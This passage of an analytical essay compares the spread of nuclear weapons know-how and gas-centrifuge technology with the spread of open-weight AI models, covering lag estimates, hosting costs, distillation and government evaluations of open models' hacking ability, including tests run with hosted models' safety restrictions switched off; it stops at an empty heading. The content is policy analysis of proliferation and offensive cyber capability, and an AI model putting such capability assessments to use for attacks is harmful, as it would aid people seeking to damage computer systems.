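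These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. All these countries had to produce their own bomb material, so nobody can tell how long design and assembly alone would have taken. They also had different budgets and degrees of urgency. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every country other than the United States succeeded in its first test, which would be surprising if the skills were extremely hard to acquire.

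Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had enough material and full access to the documents from Los Alamos, yet its first two tests, in 1953, failed badly. However, its designers had deliberately tried something new instead of copying. In Livermore's later Nth Country Experiment, newcomers produced a credible design from published sources, which seems to suggest that documents can be enough. But they never had to manufacture it, and manufacture caused most of the trouble in the real programmes.

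Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, concludes from much the same history that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a determined programme, but it causes more early failures, raises the cost and adds time. Dennis calls it a "show slower" and thinks the delay is valuable because it gives other governments time to respond. This seems about right, and it is a much smaller claim than that nuclear weapons could be uninvented.

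### Possible to rebuild, but how quickly?

Ford, who considers irreversible disarmament an illusion, argues that reinventing the bomb would be vastly easier than inventing it was. Everyone now knows it is possible, and many people understand the basics. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that this knowledge would speed up any new attempt, that civilian nuclear power and conventional explosives work keep some of the relevant skills alive, and that a group with enough bomb material might make do with a crude device that takes less skill to build.

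So there is little disagreement that a disarmed country could rebuild, but there is dispute about how long it would take. Ford's "vastly easier" is hard to reconcile with the British and Soviet records, although both countries had fewer resources than the wartime American project. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down. If rebuilding takes several years, inspectors and intelligence agencies have a fair chance of noticing the work before the weapon is ready.

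Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the argument from skills to the whole system that produces weapons, which includes materials, competent people, institutions and a shared belief that the weapons are worth having. Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, a country has stopped making the weapon but everything else is still in place, so it can restart fairly easily. In strong decline, the materials are gone, the experts have left and the institutions have closed. Ritchie argues that even then, a state that was determined enough could probably rebuild the bomb, so disarmament can become harder to reverse but is never guaranteed to last. A country with a large civilian nuclear industry also starts closer to a weapon than one without.

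The United States unintentionally lost some of its ability to make nuclear weapons. Ritchie describes how senior officials lost interest in the weapons after the Cold War, careers in the field became less attractive and the laboratories lost experienced staff. The government eventually acted to reverse the decline. According to Time, the country went three decades without manufacturing new warheads before it began preparing to do so again. By then it had spent about $5 billion overhauling old facilities, and Los Alamos was receiving $4.6 billion in one year. Restoring the lost ability was expensive even though the country had kept its laboratories and arsenal.

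### South Africa

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons itself and then given them all up. It began development in 1971 and had a weapon by 1979, according to MacKenzie's chronology. The government dismantled its six bombs at the start of the 1990s, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and admitted to the programme in 1993.

No outsiders watched the dismantling, so IAEA inspectors had to reconstruct it afterwards from the remaining uranium, the records and the accounts of the staff. This works fairly well for nuclear material, because inspectors can weigh it and compare the total with what the enrichment plant should have produced. Some uncertainty always remains, since nobody can measure a plant's past output exactly. Inspectors can also check that buildings and equipment are out of use, but they have no comparable way to measure what the engineers remember.

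A good deal of ability survived the dismantling of South Africa's arsenal. The country kept its highly enriched uranium and a civilian nuclear industry. Closing a weapons programme also does not remove the skills that scientists gained in training. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how South Africa trained its first nuclear scientists by sending them to European and American laboratories, mostly for peaceful work, and then bringing them home. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States.

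The weapons programme may also have left less to forget than the American one. MacKenzie and Spinardi write in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, that the programme took short cuts to some extent. A crude device depends less on fine judgment than the refined warheads their interviewees had designed.

Retirement has probably reduced South Africa's weapons skills more than the dismantling did. An engineer who was 30 in 1990 is 66 in 2026. Uranium keeps indefinitely, so a government that still had the material could skip producing it, the slowest stage, and focus on training people. Nobody knows how long the training would take, because no South African government has tried. The country has stayed without nuclear weapons for more than thirty years mainly because its leaders have not wanted them.

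### What a model file keeps

None of these authors applied the uninvention argument to model weights, and much of it does not carry over, because it assumes that nobody can copy an ability that nobody can write down. In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into AI systems, since programmers could not write rules for skills that nobody could state. Developers have since got round part of this barrier by training models on examples. The resulting weights resemble a skill in that nobody can read them as a set of instructions, but anyone can copy them as easily as a document.

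Copied model files also need very little upkeep, and a file that thousands of people have saved survives the kind of neglect that makes a weapons complex deteriorate. Nuclear weapons age, suppliers go out of business, and designers have to judge whether a replacement part is close enough to the original. One source quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi admitted that the documentation had never been exact enough to ensure an identical weapon. A copy of a model file is identical to the original, which a quick calculation can confirm. The owner needs storage and a computer that can run the file, but no apprentices.

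The argument still applies to the ability to train new models. Training takes experienced teams, and a long halt would presumably erode their skills, as a halt in design work erodes those of weapons designers. But every published model would remain in use. The nuclear equivalent would be a world where people had forgotten how to design bombs but could copy the old ones for almost nothing.

The skills that a model's user needs are unlikely to fade either. Unlike bomb designers, who are few and secretive, biologists and network engineers are numerous, and universities and companies train more of them every year for ordinary reasons. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that nuclear power would preserve some of the skills for making a bomb. Civilian biology and computing preserve far more of the skills needed to misuse a model.

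### How models become outdated

A model file that never changes can still become less dangerous as the world changes, at a rate that depends on the type of harm. A model that can find weaknesses in the software of 2025 becomes less dangerous as owners patch or replace that software, although many old systems stay in use for years. The facts of chemistry and biology do not change, so laboratory advice that is correct in 2025 will still be correct in 2045. Better screening of DNA orders might make that advice harder to use, but the protection would come from the screening, not from the model's age.

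People also call a model obsolete when a better one has appeared. Being obsolete in this sense offers no protection, because the old model can still do everything it could before, and its users can switch to the new one if the developer has published it. An old model may even become more capable in practice as its users connect it to better software tools or fine-tune it on newer data.

### AI in place of experienced people

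Tacit knowledge would be a much weaker obstacle if a model could supply the judgment that once took ten years to learn beside a senior designer. Machines have replaced this kind of skill before. Dennis cites the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine to do it.

Some knowledge that seems tacit just hasn't been written down. Carrigan writes that Iran lost many centrifuges before its engineers discovered that technicians had assembled them with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that unbalanced the machines. The lesson probably took weeks of work to learn, but anyone can explain it in a sentence, and a model could learn it from one article.

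Iraq's experience suggests that equipment and written information may not be enough to build a bomb. Before 1991 it bought advanced equipment from Western companies, searched the open literature thoroughly and obtained computer programs relevant to weapons, but after some fifteen years it still had no bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a shortage of skilled people for much of this, though Israel had also bombed the reactor that may have been Iraq's intended source of plutonium. The comparison with AI is imperfect because Iraq's scientists could not put questions to their machines and manuals. A user can describe a fault to a model and get suggestions about its cause, which is closer to the help an experienced colleague gives.

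Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, expect AI to lower the barriers of tacit knowledge, and ask whether detection could keep up. They represent the problem as a race between two indices. P is the ability of states to build a bomb in secret, and D is the ability of everyone else to detect them. The gap between the two is the Relative Advantage Index:

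RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P starts at 20 and D at 50, on an abstract scale. P grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, because even perfect advice would not remove the physical limits on producing material. D rises in occasional steps, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis. States make an average of 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one every twenty years. Discovery is almost certain when D is well ahead of P, but its probability falls to 10 per cent when P is well ahead.

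Allison and Herzog ran the model for three rates of AI progress. They also tried one version in which states increase their attempts up to fourfold once P is far ahead, and another with large early investments in detection.

| Scenario | Assumed doubling time | Chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years | With extra attempts when P is far ahead | With extra attempts and better detection |
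| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited AI | 36 months | 16% | 16% | Below 1% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 33% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog offer the model only as a way to structure the analysis, so its percentages are not forecasts. They did not test a language model on weapons work or observe engineers using one. They took the seven-month doubling time from general progress in AI and assumed that the ability to hide a bomb programme could grow at the same rate.

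The paper's basic results depend almost entirely on when P overtakes D. Once P is well ahead, 0.05 attempts a year, each with a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection, amount to 0.045 undetected attempts a year. P overtakes D after about 6.3 years in the slowest scenario, 4.4 in the middle one and 1.1 in the fastest, which leaves 3.7, 5.6 and 8.9 years of the decade. Multiplying these by 0.045 gives 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40 expected undetected attempts, almost exactly the paper's results. The date of overtaking depends on starting values that nobody has measured. If P started at 10 instead of 20, it would not catch up within ten years in the slowest scenario, and the chance of an undetected attempt would fall from 16 per cent to below 1 per cent.

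The slowest scenario also assumes that models level off at about the standard of a capable graduate student, but by late 2026 they had passed that standard in mathematics and programming. The fastest scenario may still be wrong, because a model can be excellent at proofs and still give limited help to an inexperienced team in a workshop. Allison and Herzog cite Montgomery's more sceptical suggestion that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, but reply that commercial AI is so common that most states probably already have people who can use it. The closest measurements come from biology, where a model outscored most experts on written troubleshooting questions, but access to models gave novices no clear advantage in completing the laboratory work.

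A user also needs some way to find out when a model is wrong. American weapons designers learned this from a voluntary three-year pause in testing that began in 1958. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees recalled that staff came to trust the computer programs more during the pause, especially as senior colleagues left. A test after the pause showed that designers had severely underestimated how ageing affected many of the weapons. A small team with an AI adviser, no experienced designer and no chance to test would be in a similar position and might produce a convincing design that did not work. Someone using a model for a cyberattack has much less of this problem, because a failed attempt is often obvious within seconds and the attacker can try again.

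## The gas centrifuge: how a controlled technology spread anyway

A shortage of skill slows a bomb programme, and since the 1950s governments have tried to slow such programmes further by restricting access to equipment and designs. The gas centrifuge has tested this policy harder than any other technology. It spins uranium as a gas to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier atoms, much as a dairy separator takes cream from milk. One machine achieves very little, so an enrichment plant links many into a cascade. The United States first blocked an export of centrifuges in 1954. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012) quotes the centrifuge historian R. Scott Kemp as saying that at least twenty countries had built or acquired the technology by 2012.

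### From the Soviet Union to North Korea

American scientists tried centrifuges during the Second World War and gave up because the machines kept breaking down. The Soviet Union solved the problem with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Back to the future*, one of them, Gernot Zippe, began working on centrifuges there in 1946 and had joined a West German company by 1956. Early in 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission brought Zippe to Washington to describe the Soviet machine, which was far simpler than anything under development in the West. He spent 1958 to 1960 reproducing it at the University of Virginia.

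American officials soon saw the danger. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) includes a February 1960 study by Union Carbide, a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission. Union Carbide concluded that it would "not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant that could supply a few weapons. It allowed five years for a highly industrial country such as Sweden, six and a half for an intermediate one such as Brazil, and eight for a non-industrial one such as Egypt, which would need foreign help. In 1964 it revised the first two figures to eight and nine years, or to five and seven for a country that knew about the American work. By these estimates, American secrecy would delay a highly industrial country by three years and an intermediate one by two.

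The United States wanted its allies to keep their centrifuge research secret too, and in 1960 and 1961 it informally agreed with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands that all four would classify their work (Burr 2015, *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*). John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that anyone could keep such a secret but thought secrecy was "worth trying". British experts later pointed out that enough research was already public for a country to build an inefficient centrifuge, which could still make bomb material.

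The three European countries later combined their programmes in Urenco, a consortium that enriches uranium for power reactors. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole blueprints from its Dutch operation. Pakistan used a secret purchasing network to buy the equipment it could not make, and Khan later used the same network to sell centrifuge technology abroad. The later transfers can be dated from *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, and the IAEA's report on Libya, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008).

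| Country | Khan's help began | What it received | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pakistan | Mid-1970s | Stolen Urenco blueprints | A secret enrichment plant within a few years |
| Iran | Late 1980s | Drawings and sample machines | Ten models of centrifuge by 2023 |
| Libya | 1991 | Drawings and parts, then 20 assembled machines in 1997 | No complete cascade by April 2002 |
| North Korea | About 2000 | About two dozen machines | A plant with about 2,000 machines in 2010 |

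About 18 years passed between Zippe's briefing in Washington and Khan's theft, and another 25 before the technology reached North Korea. The secrecy agreement lasted about 15 years before Khan's theft defeated it.

### Kemp's case against technology controls

Gaseous diffusion, the older way of enriching uranium, needed enormous plants. Union Carbide estimated that a small centrifuge plant would draw about four megawatts, compared with hundreds or thousands for diffusion, and would fit in a modest building that outsiders would struggle to find. Kemp, quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), puts the minimum staff for one bomb a year at a few engineers and a few dozen technicians. Their plant would fit in a school cafeteria and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

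Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that controls on technology can no longer stop a state that wants enriched uranium. The basic centrifuge is a 1960s design, and ordinary industry has since improved almost everywhere. Kemp concludes that nearly all states could now build one without foreign help or materials that export controls can cover. Because a secret plant is also very hard to detect, Kemp wants governments to concentrate on why states seek the bomb.

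This contradicted the common view that states seeking nuclear weapons rarely build a programme alone. The Carnegie Endowment's *Parsing Hype* (2010) records an event at which the political scientist Matthew Kroenig and the analyst David Albright discussed the states, companies and smuggling networks that help them. Kemp's evidence came from the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviews with technical directors in nearly a dozen countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports the finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "a minimum of technical and human resources". In one of Kemp's examples, a team of no more than 15 people at the American company Union Carbide took 15 months in the early 1960s to master the machine, make all its parts and run a small cascade.

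The evidence is strong for countries with some industry. It is weaker for the poorest, because the independent developers included industrialised countries such as Italy and Sweden, and a Union Carbide team had the support of one of America's best laboratories. A country that has built a few working centrifuges must also make and run many more. Kemp concedes part of this in MIT News' *3 Questions*, saying that the remaining hard part is knowing how to run a research programme. Kemp thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, lacked this ability.

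Kemp suggests that many countries that could have built a nuclear weapon did not because doing so would have put strong economic and security ties at risk. Since these countries already had the means, their restraint is better evidence for demand-side tools than the technical history is.

### Why programmes became slower

Bomb programmes slowed down as centrifuges spread, although they should have sped up if access to technology were all that mattered. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, counted seven countries that started dedicated weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started after 1970, three had succeeded by 2012, in about 17 years on average, while six had failed and Iran's outcome was undecided. The sample is small, but luck is an unlikely explanation. If the six failures had been spread at random among the 16 projects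 with a known outcome, all six would have been in the later group about 1% of the time.

Hymans gives export controls and inspections some credit but notes that they became strong only in the 1990s, at least twenty years after the slowdown began. He attributes the slowdown mainly to bad management. Many of the later projects belonged to authoritarian governments with weak institutions, whose leaders bullied their scientists and meddled in technical decisions. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who ran Iraq's programme, asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The scientist thought it would take two years but said one, and was given 45 days. In the rush that followed, an expensive rotor cracked on its first test. Iraq spent ten years and $1 billion without producing any weapons-grade uranium.

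Institutional quality is hard to measure, and analysts who know a programme failed can easily find bad management in it. But even if Hymans is only partly right, Kemp's "within reach" describes what a competent government could do, and many of the governments that wanted a bomb were not competent. This is of little help to anyone designing controls, because outsiders can't decide how well a programme is managed.

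Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that Khan's network slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Khan had stolen incomplete plans for a complicated design that Urenco had already abandoned, and the plans did not explain the designers' choices. Pakistan dropped its work on a simpler machine to follow these plans. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the resulting design took six years to complete, while countries that developed simple machines for themselves took two years on average. Iran and Libya then had the same difficulties as Pakistan and also received worn and broken parts. Because all the customers used the same parts, intelligence agencies also learned which orders to look for.

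North Korea did better with Khan's centrifuges, choosing a superior design and soon making the parts itself. Montgomery replies that the country's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the centrifuges did not bring that test forward, although they probably enlarged the later stockpile.

The six-year figure is for a more advanced machine than the two-year figure, so the gap between them overstates how much the stolen plans delayed Pakistan. Montgomery's argument also depends on customers who made a poor choice. A government that had read Kemp could avoid that mistake by developing the simple machine at home, without buying anything suspicious. Kemp may therefore be right about capable states even if Montgomery is right about Khan's customers.

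Some of the most determined states still relied on buying abroad. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Outlawing State Sponsored Nuclear Procurement Programs* (2016) finds that illicit foreign purchases played a crucial role in the Iranian and North Korean programmes. Export controls could target these purchases, but buyers found ways to evade them. The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* describes how Khan's network used false papers to send components to places with weak export laws, including Dubai and Malaysia, and then secretly shipped them on. Controls made the programmes slower, more expensive and easier to spy on, but nobody has a good estimate of how many years they added.

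### The BBC China and Libya

Libya placed the largest order of any of Khan's customers and got little for its money. According to the IAEA, Khan first offered it centrifuges in January 1984, but a senior Libyan official thought the project too demanding for the country. A later deal brought drawings and some parts in 1991, but a United Nations embargo then interrupted it, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Libya tried again in 1995 and got a single centrifuge to work in October 2000. It also ordered 10,000 more advanced machines. Khan's network used suppliers and middlemen in 13 countries to fill the order, and large deliveries began in December 2002, but the rotating parts never arrived. Hymans notes that inspectors later found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

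On 4 October 2003 a German ship, the BBC China, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy on its way to Tripoli. American and Italian officials removed five containers holding thousands of centrifuge parts that had come from a factory in Malaysia. They knew which containers to take because, according to Montgomery, American and British intelligence had known about the Libyan deal by 2000 and had followed these parts from the factory.

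Physical cargo gave the agencies several chances. RUSI puts the whole Libyan order at about a million parts, and the shipment on the BBC China was the fourth from the Malaysian factory. If each shipment has an independent chance p of being caught, the chance of catching at least one out of n is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 20 per cent, a smuggler who sends four shipments has a 59 per cent chance of losing at least one, and a smuggler who sends ten has an 89 per cent chance. These figures are illustrative. The real chances were not independent, because a source inside the network could report on many shipments at once. Even so, another container of advanced parts on the same ship escaped attention, according to the Arms Control Association.

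Libya had begun secret talks with the United States and Britain about six months before the seizure, which is often credited with making it give up its programme. HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* reports that Libya had not yet set a date for inspectors to visit. They were in the country within two weeks of the seizure. According to RUSI, the cargo let the negotiators show how much they knew without exposing their sources, which left Muammar Gaddafi less room to manoeuvre. Libya renounced its weapons programme on 19 December, and the United States and Britain dismantled and removed what remained in 2004. The seizure probably sped up a bargain that Gaddafi was already considering. Montgomery notes that the programme may have been meant partly as a bargaining chip from the start.

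The capture also led investigators to other suppliers. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* describes a raid in Johannesburg that uncovered a huge system built to run 1,000 of Libya's centrifuges. American and British investigators identified only about half a dozen key workshops, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, so closing a few of them crippled the network. And once Gaddafi decided to settle, a single government could hand over Libya's whole programme.

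RUSI found no comparably important interdiction in the next twenty years. Unlike Libya, Iran and North Korea kept their centrifuges and improved them.

### From crates to files

The IAEA's investigators also found that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, existed in electronic form. Dawn's *Network used net to diffuse knowhow* (2008) points out that this made it available to a potentially unlimited number of clients. The IAEA put Libya's weapon documents under seal, but it could not know who else had copies of the network's files.

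Published model weights are harder to contain than those files. Khan's customers received plans for machines they still had to build, whereas someone who downloads a model has a complete, working product. They face no equivalent of the missing drawings and worn-out parts that delayed Pakistan and Libya. Governments have no cargo to intercept or handful of workshops to close, and none could hand over every copy as Gaddafi handed over Libya's programme. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) predicts that small, hidden, modified and open-weight models will together make AI less visible to regulators and harder to control.

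People may still need physical goods to use a model's dangerous capabilities. Suppliers of biological materials and equipment could watch for suspicious orders, as intelligence agencies watched for centrifuge parts. Montgomery expects people who try to use digital technologies to face the same obstacles as those who tried to use centrifuges, including poor organisation and a lack of tacit knowledge. But Khan had only three known foreign customers, so the failure of one was a third of the total. A high failure rate offers less protection when a model has many users, because some may still succeed. Poor organisation may also hinder a small group less, because it has no large bureaucracy to manage.

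Cyberattacks leave much less to intercept. The companies that host open models or rent out hardware to run them are among the few suppliers a government could ask to watch for misuse.

Before a model is released, its situation is closer to that of the centrifuge in 1960, when a few governments held the important knowledge and could agree to keep it secret. Their agreement held for about fifteen years. Open models are an estimated six months to a year behind the best hosted ones, so a developer who withholds a model may gain only that much time unless its competitors hold back too.

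## From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3: who gained which capability, and how fast

Since 2024, the main open releases have come out roughly two to six months after the first hosted model of similar general ability. What people can do with these releases varies, because the largest open models need expensive hardware and causing the most serious harms takes much more than a model.

### From R1 to K3.1 Pro

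DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 has 671 billion parameters and was one of the first open reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open release with the first hosted model that reached the same score on a general index of ability. R1 was 130 days behind, which matches the time since OpenAI released o1-preview.

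Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The model was 95 days behind on the same index. The company's accompanying description, *Kimi K3*, lists the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times R1's.

Moonshot had a commercial reason to publish K3's weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that within three days of the launch, demand had overwhelmed Moonshot's computers and the company stopped taking new subscribers. American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. Once the weights were public, companies elsewhere could run K3 on their own chips and serve customers that Moonshot could not. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the magazine that the chip shortage makes publishing weights more attractive to Chinese developers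 but does not fully explain why they do it. Export controls on chips may therefore have encouraged the spread of Chinese models.

Kimi K3.1 Pro followed on 4 November. It is K3 with much more computing spent on the later stages of training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. On 3 December it was the strongest open model on Raschka's index, with 337 points against 368 for Anthropic's hosted Claude Fable 5.2. The strongest American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323.

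The licences have become stricter, but mainly towards business rivals. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the model. In 2025 Moonshot asked only very large commercial users of its K2 model to display the model's name, but K3's licence requires a separate agreement from any business that sells access to models and belongs to a group with revenue above $20 million a year (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

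### What it takes to run them

A computer that runs a model has to hold all its parameters in memory. A model with N parameters, stored at b bits each, takes up about

N × b / 8 bytes

R1 uses 8 bits for most of its parameters, so it needs about 670 gigabytes, which fits in one server with eight large data-centre chips. K3 uses 4 bits for most of its parameters. Its file would be 1,400 gigabytes if all of them used 4 bits, but some use more, so it is 1,560 gigabytes. K3 activates only 104 billion parameters for each piece of text, which saves computation but little memory, since the next piece may need different ones.

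DeepSeek also published six much smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers, a technique called distillation.

| Model | Weights published | Parameters | Licence | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models distilled from R1 | 20 January 2025 | 1.5 to 70 billion | MIT, plus the terms of the models DeepSeek started from | A laptop for the smallest, one workstation for the largest |
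| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 671 billion | MIT | One eight-chip server |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Moonshot's own | 64 or more chips recommended, 16 sufficient |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | About 3 trillion | An open licence, by Moonshot's announcement | Probably the same as K3 |

Moonshot recommends 64 chips and has not published a minimum, according to the hosting company Northflank. That number suits a company serving many customers at once. Lambda, another hosting company, ran K3 on 16 chips, and NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* guide lists set-ups with 16 or 32, depending on the type of chip. Assuming a chip rents for $4 an hour, 16 cost about $1,500 a day. A company, a government department or a successful criminal group could afford that, but most individuals could not.

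An individual can still use K3 through a host. On the day the weights came out, seven companies were already offering it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Most charged $3 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $15 per million output tokens. But the host can see what its customers ask and can close their accounts, and for now there is seldom a cheap way to use K3 privately.

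### Measuring the lag

Raschka's method is easy to state exactly. Let s be the best score of any open model on date t, and let τ(s) be the date on which a hosted model first reached that score. The lag is then:

L(t) = t − τ(s)

The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December. A single figure for the lag can therefore depend heavily on whether the analyst measured it just after a release or just before the next one.

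The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem by combining many tests into one index. Its *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for 2026, measured in May, up from about three months in October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of task that models can complete and found a lag of about 4.4 months. On Mozilla's figures, task length for hosted models doubles every 5.5 months, so the best hosted models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open-weight models can.

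These figures are less precise than they look. Epoch AI scored the open model Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, at 151.6, with a plausible range of 148 to 159. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a hosted model released three days later, scored 158.2, within that range. The average over many models is more reliable than any one comparison, but an estimate of four months could easily be off by a month.

The choice of tests probably makes open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or by accident, but not for private ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which used tests that were less public, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to FutureSearch. British government testers found it five months behind on a set of hacking tasks.

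The gap is also not steadily closing. Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in July 2024, closer than R1, K3 or Ergo (175 days) at release. But open models have become more capable. A lag of about four months gave the public the abilities of late 2024 in early 2025, and the same lag now gives it those of the summer of 2026. Zhang's six months to a year looks somewhat long for general ability, although CAISI's eight months falls within it. All these figures count only hosted models that the public can use, and the companies' unreleased models may be further ahead.

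### Open models and cyberattacks

A model's general ability is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open models lag behind the frontier in hacking alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

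The first part used 70 separate tasks, some solvable by a technically minded beginner and others requiring an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models released four months before it. The second part tested whether a model could carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

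The open models were also cheaper to run:

| AISI's comparison | Hosted model | Open model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One long attempt at the simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| Average task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Average task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

The last two rows are the fairer comparison, because V4-Pro got less far into the network for its $1.19. All the figures use advertised prices, so somebody who rents their own hardware might pay more or less. Even so, an attacker who pays $0.28 per attempt can try about 45 times as often for the same money as one who pays $12.50 with a rival model.

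AISI cautions that its simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack and were too few to support firm conclusions. It also did not try hard to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The most important caveat is that in April 2026 two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and AISI cannot predict from this study whether open models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

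K3 had apparently not done so by the summer. AISI and CAISI jointly tested it on 41 real flaws from the Chrome browser. K3 was the best open model so far but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the most capable hosted models, with their restrictions switched off, did so on an average of 20 flaws. K3's own restrictions did not block any of the work in its test.

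Epoch AI's latest estimate, from October 2026, puts the best open model on its cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Lyptus Research had earlier measured about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. The narrowing that AISI saw may have been temporary, or the tests may differ. A model that is half a year behind can still do real damage. In another Epoch test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

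Some developers have started to delay or change their releases because of cyber risk. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for a time. Moonshot said it had removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training so that the release would not advance what freely available models could do. On Moonshot's own test of attacking real software, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version 81 per cent, while DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

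Moonshot's cuts are an example of the marginal test. The uncut model would have been the most dangerous open one on this measure, and the cuts brought its score just below DeepSeek's. But K3 had solved only 33.3 per cent three months earlier, so Moonshot's own open models still gained almost 48 points. If DeepSeek had scored 95, the test would have allowed Moonshot to publish the uncut version.

### Distillation and cheaper computing

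Distillation spreads a capability in two ways. A developer can use a large model's answers to train a smaller one, which then runs on cheaper hardware. DeepSeek made its six small models this way, using about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. Because the small model is trained on worked solutions, it does not have to learn the methods by trial and error. A developer can also distil a competitor's hosted model by asking it many questions and training on the answers, which helps a company with fewer chips catch up.

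The Decoder raises distillation as a possible explanation for K3's weakness at attacks. A student model would learn little about subjects its teacher refuses to discuss, and American hosted models refuse many requests about hacking. If this is right, restrictions on hosted models also limit what later open models can learn from them. The restrictions would not fully prevent open models from gaining attack skills, however. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to be better at programming, and the model also became very good at finding ways to attack software.

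Over the longer term, capabilities spread because computing gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better chips and more efficient training methods. A given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford to reach it (the access effect), and the richest developers can reach new levels of performance (the performance effect). Dangerous capabilities therefore tend to appear first at a few large companies and spread later.

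Suppose a capability costs C₀ to train today and the cost halves every h months. After t months it costs

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

If a model costs $100 million to train and that cost halves every eight months, it falls below $1 million after about four and a half years. A group with $1 million would have to wait until then to train the model. If the weights are published, the group doesn't have to wait and pays only to run the model, which also gets cheaper over time. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less.

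If that pattern holds, a model with K3's general scores should run on a good home computer by the spring or summer of 2027. General scores may overstate what small models can do, though. A small model has less room for obscure facts, which someone stuck on a laboratory problem often needs.

### Who gains what

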